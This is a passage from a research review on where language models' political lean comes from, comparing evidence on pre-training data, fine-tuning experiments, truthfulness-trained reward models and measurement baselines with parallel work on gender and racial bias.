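A political version of the cognitive-bias experiment would fine-tune two base models on the same two sets of post-training data and measure the lean of all four resulting models. The base models would need clearly different leans, because otherwise the results couldn't group by base model even if the lean came from pre-training. The comparison by Aldahoul and colleagues hints that post-training data would matter more for politics than for cognitive biases. Their three base models were about 2.4 points apart on the 2022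 questions but ended up close together after post-training. However, each developer used its own post-training data, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the base model from the effect of the data.

### Fine-tuning a model towards the left or right

If post-training can create a lean, developers should also be able to change one on purpose. Weeber and colleagues began by asking each of 15 multilingual, instruction-tuned models about the 239 European voting-advice statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Six answered consistently enough for further analysis, and all of those except Llama 3.1 8B leaned left on average.

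Weeber and colleagues then trained two of the most reliable models further with DPO, using party manifestos. For each manifesto statement, they marked agreement or disagreement as the better answer, depending on whether they wanted a more left-leaning or right-leaning model. The models' opinions shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages, although the training text was only in English. In the experiments with Chinese state media, by contrast, the added text affected English answers less than Chinese ones. The two results are compatible, because the European study used more closely related languages and a different training method.

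The original models' political views also differed little between languages, even though public opinion varies considerably across Europe. We would expect larger differences if a model learned separate views from each language's web text. Each model may instead have one set of views across languages, which could come from English pre-training text or from post-training.

Stammbach and colleagues had earlier trained Llama 3.1 8B on data from a Swiss voting-advice application to make its political arguments more varied. According to Ceron and colleagues, this and similar work shows that researchers can change a model's lean slightly and make it less left-leaning. Companies use far more data and computing power than these experiments did, so the small shifts don't mean that post-training is weak.

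The choice of training method may also limit the effect. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) describes training Gemma 3 27B to speak for political parties, first with SFT and then with DPO. It argues that SFT makes partisan text more likely but doesn't remove the base model's tendency toward encyclopedic neutrality, so the model returns to neutral answers when challenged. DPO, it argues, also makes those neutral answers less likely. This is an argument for the design, not a measured comparison, but it would help explain why example conversations might produce a weaker lean than preference training.

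Like continued pre-training on partisan news, these experiments don't show where chatbots' original lean came from. Ordinary post-training data contain little political text.

### Can training on facts produce a political lean?

Fulay and colleagues tested whether post-training can produce a political lean without political text. They trained reward models to score true statements higher than false ones, starting from Pythia base models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separately on each of four datasets: questions that invite common misconceptions, claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, and simple true and false statements written by language models. About 2% of the first dataset and less than 1% of the others touched on politics, and the researchers removed the political items they found.

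They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements. GPT-3.5 had written each pair, with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The gap usually grew with model size. Three reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences also gave higher scores to the left-leaning statements.

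Left-leaning statements may score higher because they are more often true. This is plausible for climate change, but it doesn't fit the overall pattern well. By our calculation from the published regression, the left-leaning statement scored 0.23 points higher on labour unions and only 0.07 higher on climate change. On the death penalty, the right-leaning statement scored 0.15 higher. Disagreements over unions and the death penalty depend heavily on values, so factual accuracy can't easily account for the largest gaps. If accuracy were the cause, balancing the partisan documents in a corpus would not remove the lean.

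The models might also have learned superficial cues. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not", a reward model could give both lower scores. Fulay and colleagues checked by training a very simple model that used only short word sequences. It reproduced the political pattern for the facts written by language models, but not for the other three datasets. Such cues may therefore explain part of the result. A count of partisan documents would miss them, because they appear in text that isn't about politics.

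The base models may also have already learned to associate left-leaning positions with factual writing. Suppose the left-leaning text in a corpus came mostly from scientific and reference works, and the right-leaning text mostly from opinion blogs. Training a model to favour factual statements could then also make it favour left-leaning ones, even if the corpus contained equal numbers of documents from each side. The lean would come from how political views and writing styles occur together in the pre-training text. Fulay and colleagues suggest that knowledge from pre-training may influence the differences between topics, but they leave the source of the overall lean open.

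The test statements themselves could also contribute. GPT-3.5, which leans left in several studies, may have written more convincing statements for the left, which would make the reward models appear more biased than they are. Using statements by human writers from both sides would help to settle this. Another test would be to reverse the labels so that the reward models learned to favour false statements. If they then favoured right-leaning statements, that would suggest the lean is related to how the models distinguish true from false. If they still favoured left-leaning ones, the base models or the test statements would be a more likely source.

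## Does the link between data and bias hold for politics as it does for gender and race?

Much of the evidence on gender bias comes from counting gendered words, comparing the counts with employment figures, and swapping pronouns without having to rewrite the rest of the document. These methods are harder to apply to race, and harder still to politics. The weaker evidence for politics could mean that political bias is less closely linked to training data, or only that the link is harder to detect.

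### Counting words and reading arguments

A program needs only a list of occupations and a list of pronouns to record that "nurse" appears near "she" in the sentence "The nurse said she would be back in an hour." The count means much the same whatever the rest of the document is about.

A paragraph on migration policy might read: "The region admitted 4,000 seasonal workers last year. Farmers say their fruit would otherwise have rotted. Rents in the nearest towns rose by a fifth. The government should admit fewer workers until it has built more housing." Most readers would say it favours stricter rules. If the last sentence becomes "The government should build more housing so that it can admit more workers", the paragraph favours the opposite policy. Yet "workers" still appears near "rents", "housing" and "government", so a table of which words appear near each other would barely change.

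Someone therefore has to read political text, and readers disagree about it far more often than two people counting pronouns near "nurse" would. Ceron and colleagues had two annotators label 200 documents from Dolma and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.66, but it was 0.89 for environmental protection and only 0.48 for restrictive financial policy.

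The difference is one of degree, though. Prejudice against African American English doesn't depend on a short list of words either, which is one reason nobody has traced it to particular documents. Politics also has some effect on vocabulary. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) describes a classifier that uses the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B as the model processes tweets by members of Congress. Given one Democratic and one Republican tweet, the classifier ranks them correctly 93.5% of the time. The model thus has something like a party axis, comparable to the line between "she" and "he" in word embeddings. But politicians' tweets are unusually partisan, and the classifier may be detecting slogans and favourite topics instead of positions.

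### Biased compared with what?

Researchers can compare a model's associations between gender and occupation with labour market data, as Garg and colleagues did for word embeddings using the census. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, made a similar comparison for the smallest version of GPT-2. They collected 396,000 completions of sentences such as "The woman works as a …" and "The Hispanic man works as a …", then matched 44 of the 50 jobs the model named most often to US employment statistics for 2019.

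GPT-2 broadly reproduced the share of women in each job, but its errors made the jobs look less segregated by gender than they are. It overstated women's share by an average of 8.7 percentage points in jobs where they hold less than a quarter of the posts, and understated it by 6.5 points in jobs where they hold more than three quarters.

The result looks worse if we ask which jobs GPT-2 gives to women. It made 11% of them nurses, while about 4% of working American women are nurses. Its five most common jobs for women made up 41% of its answers, compared with 17% for the top five in the real data. A model can get the gender split within nursing roughly right and still mention nursing far too often. So even with good statistics, the size of the bias depends on which proportion researchers compare. Researchers also can't use the statistics to settle whether a model should reflect the labour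 market or correct for its inequalities, and Kirk and colleagues leave that question open.

They also tested sentences about liberal and conservative men and women, but found no employment data detailed enough for a comparison. Population figures do exist for political affiliation itself. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini gave a liberal affiliation to 499 of 500 men and all 500 women. The published effect sizes imply that the real shares are about 26% of men and 39% of women. The model was clearly wrong about who holds which views, but this error doesn't tell us which views a model should express when someone asks for its own.

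There are at least four candidates for a political baseline, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same corpus. In Ceron and colleagues' sample of the Pile, 77% of the documents that took a side on expanded environmental protection supported it (a stance score of 0.54). The 50% in this table follows from the definition of equal shares, and the other three baselines are invented:

| Baseline | Support under that baseline | Verdict on a corpus with 77% support |
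|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 27 points too favourable |
| Public opinion | 65% | 12 points too favourable |
| The published record | 77% | Balanced |
| Expert consensus | 95% | 18 points too unfavourable |

Equal shares are easy to calculate once someone has decided which political positions deserve one. Ceron and colleagues don't recommend an equal balance, and point out that giving every opinion the same space could mean including defences of Nazism.

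Public opinion avoids that problem because few people hold fringe views. However, Americans and Europeans disagree about what is moderate, and a corpus that covers twenty years of writing can't match this year's polls on an issue where public opinion has changed.

If the baseline is everything that people have published, any faithful sample counts as balanced, even one from a country where the government controls the press. Nobody can measure all of that material, and rough substitutes give odd results. For example, the news outlets on Ceron and colleagues' list were the 94 most visited in the United States in 2019, and 79% of them leaned left. Only 64% of the partisan documents in Dolma 3 leaned left, so the corpus looks tilted to the right compared with those outlets, though the comparison ignores how much each outlet publishes.

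Expert consensus is the natural standard for factual questions. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that a model that gave false or fringe claims equal weight would seem more neutral but be less honest. But scientists who agree on the causes of climate change can still disagree about a carbon tax, because the choice also depends on who should pay.

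Researchers can avoid choosing a baseline if they measure errors instead of opinions. In *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) had models predict how members of the European Parliament voted, then checked the predictions against the official record. The models were more accurate for centrist groups than for the far left and far right. As in the test with Swiss members of parliament, though, this accuracy doesn't show a model's own political lean.

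Without an agreed baseline, it is hard to show that a corpus is biased or to measure by how much. This is less of a problem when testing whether training data causes a model's bias, because an experiment that compares two versions of a model doesn't need a neutral point.

### When the text and the test don't match

To find out whether a model exaggerates the bias in its data, researchers can use the data themselves as the baseline. Even for gender, this is easy to get wrong. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written prompts and learned from captioned images. They compared the proportion of women in its pictures of 62 occupations with the proportion in training images whose captions named the same occupation. They defined amplification as

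(distance of generated images from 50% women) − (distance of training images from 50% women)

At first the model seemed to amplify the bias by 12.57 percentage points. But the prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the captions did. Captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Among training images of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had a caption that gave the gender, compared with 30% of those showing men. The full set of captions therefore included many unusual cases that the prompts didn't ask for. As Seshadri and colleagues made the captions and prompts more alike, the amplification shrank:

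| Comparison | Apparent amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure was partly predetermined, because many captions specified which gender to draw. Among captions without gender words, it was 2.05. Some amplification may be real, but most of the original figure came from the mismatch.

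Studies of political bias have a similar problem. Researchers usually ask a model short survey questions, then score a corpus of essays, news reports and comments. The topics can differ too, as when test statements about the European Union are compared with documents about American wars. A party newsletter that announces its politics may also work like a caption that says "female mechanic". The model learns from it how that party writes, but this may have little influence on its answer to a question that names no party. If the pages most like a survey question lean further left than the corpus as a whole, a model that faithfully reproduced them would appear to exaggerate the bias in its data. Researchers could check this by scoring such pages separately, including question-and-answer sites and reference works.

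The same caution applies to gender bias in text, where the carefully balanced sentences in WinoBias look little like web pages.

### Reversing a pronoun and reversing an argument

When researchers swapped the pronouns in pre-training text, bias fell. There were few other explanations for the drop, because swapping pronouns leaves most of a document the same. For example, changing "The nurse said she was tired" to "The nurse said he was tired" doesn't change the event, the style or the source. The method isn't perfect, since swapping the pronouns in a biography makes it false.

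Reversing the politics of a sentence is harder. Suppose a left-leaning article reads: "After the city raised its minimum wage, a university study found that low-paid workers earned more." An editor who wants the opposite slant has several options, each with a side effect:

| Edited ending | What else changes |
|---|---|
| "… a university study found that low-paid workers lost hours." | The finding, which is now false unless the study also reported it |
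| "… a business group reported that low-paid workers lost hours." | The source, and perhaps its reliability |
| "… a university study found that low-paid workers earned more, while small firms struggled to pay them." | The length and emphasis, and there is a new claim to check |

These side effects can themselves have political effects. Fulay and colleagues found that training reward models to prefer true statements usually made them favour left-leaning statements. If the edited documents were less accurate than the originals, a later shift to the right might come from the inaccuracy rather than the political arguments.

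Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, come closer to a clean comparison. They wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 write a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer to each in dry academic prose. They banned the names of parties and politicians, and checked that every answer was factually defensible. Then they fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers. The fine-tuning also shifted the models' answers on other subjects, including criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the left-leaning set moved them 0.168 to the left and the right-leaning set moved them 0.186 to the right.

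Graham and colleagues' controls show why such an experiment needs several versions of the text. Training on the balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right of where it started, perhaps because those answers were less left-leaning than the model's own. Comparing the right-leaning version with the original model would therefore overstate the effect of the slant. Style matters too, since the shifts were smaller when the same content was rewritten in a chattier tone. Some of the learning was shallow. In questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork, the models trained on right-leaning economics chose "right", "clockwise" or similar options 54% of the time, compared with 42% for those trained on left-leaning economics.

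This experiment used fine-tuning on a finished chatbot. To test pre-training in the same way, researchers would need to rewrite real documents into matched left-leaning and right-leaning versions, and have readers from both parties check that the two were equally accurate and persuasive. They would also need a third version with the politics unchanged, because rewriting alters the style of web text. The match would still be imperfect, because people argue for a policy partly by choosing which facts to mention, and researchers would have to decide how much of that choice counts as politics.

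### Does post-training have opposite effects?

Post-training appears to reduce social bias and increase political bias. For social bias, the reduction is mostly in what models say openly. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) reports that post-training cut Llama 3's agreement with explicit racial stereotypes to almost 0% but increased its implicit bias, which tests measure indirectly through associations. In *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025), two small Llama 3.2 models showed less explicit bias as training went on, while their implicit bias stayed about the same. This fits the earlier finding that human feedback improved what GPT-3.5 said about African Americans but not how it judged speakers of their dialect.

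On political surveys, base models near the centre usually moved left after post-training. The contrast with social bias may arise partly because researchers label similar changes differently. The same post-training examples could teach a model to reject "Women make worse leaders than men" and to accept "Companies should do more to promote women". The first change would count as less bias on a stereotype test, and the second would count as a lean to the left on a political survey.

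The result also depends on the format of the test. Tam gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B 84 sentence openings to continue freely. The base model took partisan positions, though not always for the same side. It wrote that abortion access is "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All, a plan for public health insurance, would "be a disaster for the American people". The post-trained version wrote balanced overviews. Tam suggests that the left lean in many studies may come from forcing models to agree or disagree.

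That can't be the whole explanation, because American readers from both parties also perceived a left lean in answers that models wrote freely. Tam tested only one small model from 2024, but the experiment shows a closer parallel with social bias. Differences between the parties remained in the model's internal state after post-training, even though they no longer showed in its text, much as implicit stereotypes survive when explicit ones disappear.

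Training models against social bias might cause their political lean. Hagendorff argues that something like this is unavoidable, because developers train models to avoid harm, treat groups fairly and tell the truth. He says these aims are closer to progressive than to conservative priorities, and that developers' guidelines leave out values such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. He supports this with argument rather than an experiment, and "unavoidable" is too strong, because Grok recommended mostly Republican candidates and Gemini presented both sides in nearly all its answers to the Washington Post. A model can also refuse to stereotype people without taking a particular view on trade or public debt. Training it to avoid stereotypes might still shift its views on those issues, but that would have to be tested.

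No published experiment appears to have tested this idea directly, so it remains a hypothesis. The closest supporting evidence comes from another dataset by Graham and colleagues, with 50 questions about hiring, performance reviews and workplace conflict. The answers focused on diversity and inclusion, and tended to explain individual problems in terms of wider structures. Fine-tuning on them moved GPT-4.1's answers on other subjects 0.152 to the left, about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics dataset did. But structural explanations are characteristic of the left, so the dataset did more than discourage stereotypes. The study also had no matching set of neutral workplace advice for comparison.

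*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by contrast, provides evidence that social bias can fall without a visible shift to the left. It compares two models whose training differed only in the "constitution", a list of principles for choosing the better of two answers. One list came from Anthropic and the other from members of the American public. The model trained with the public's list showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, but the two models did not measurably differ in which political groups' opinions they resembled most. However, both lists discouraged discrimination, so the experiment did not test the effect of adding such training to a model that had none. The public's list also stressed impartiality, and the resulting model declined political questions more often, which could have hidden a shift.

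Changing a model for reasons unrelated to politics can shift its political leaning left or right. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) adjusted models' internal activations, without retraining, to reduce hallucination. This made Gemma 2 2B more left-leaning and Llama 3.1 8B more right-leaning.

A direct test would give two copies of a base model the same post-training, but add examples of rejecting stereotypes for one copy and an equal number of unrelated refusals for the other. Researchers would first confirm that stereotyping had fallen in the first copy, then ask both copies about subjects such as taxes, trade and energy. Questions about discrimination law would be a poor test because the added examples might affect those answers directly. If the first copy's economic answers were further left than the second's, part of the political lean would be a side effect of reducing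 social bias, and rebalancing the pre-training corpus would not remove that part.

### Strength of the evidence

In this table, "strong" means that several well-controlled studies agree, and "weak" means that the results are few, indirect or inconsistent.

| Claim | Gender | Race | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training text contains the bias | Strong | Moderate: clear for names, little measured for dialect | Strong for the direction, weak for the size |
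| Models match their training text | Strong | Moderate | Moderate: few issues, and a general lean could explain much of the match |
| Changing the text changes the model | Strong | Weak | Moderate: mostly from further training of existing models |
| The original pre-training corpus caused the bias | Moderate: edited reruns cover only part of training | Weak | Weak: no edited rerun exists |
| Post-training changes the bias | Moderate: less explicit bias, little change in implicit bias | Moderate: less explicit bias, while implicit bias persists or grows | Strong for surveys, unclear for free text |
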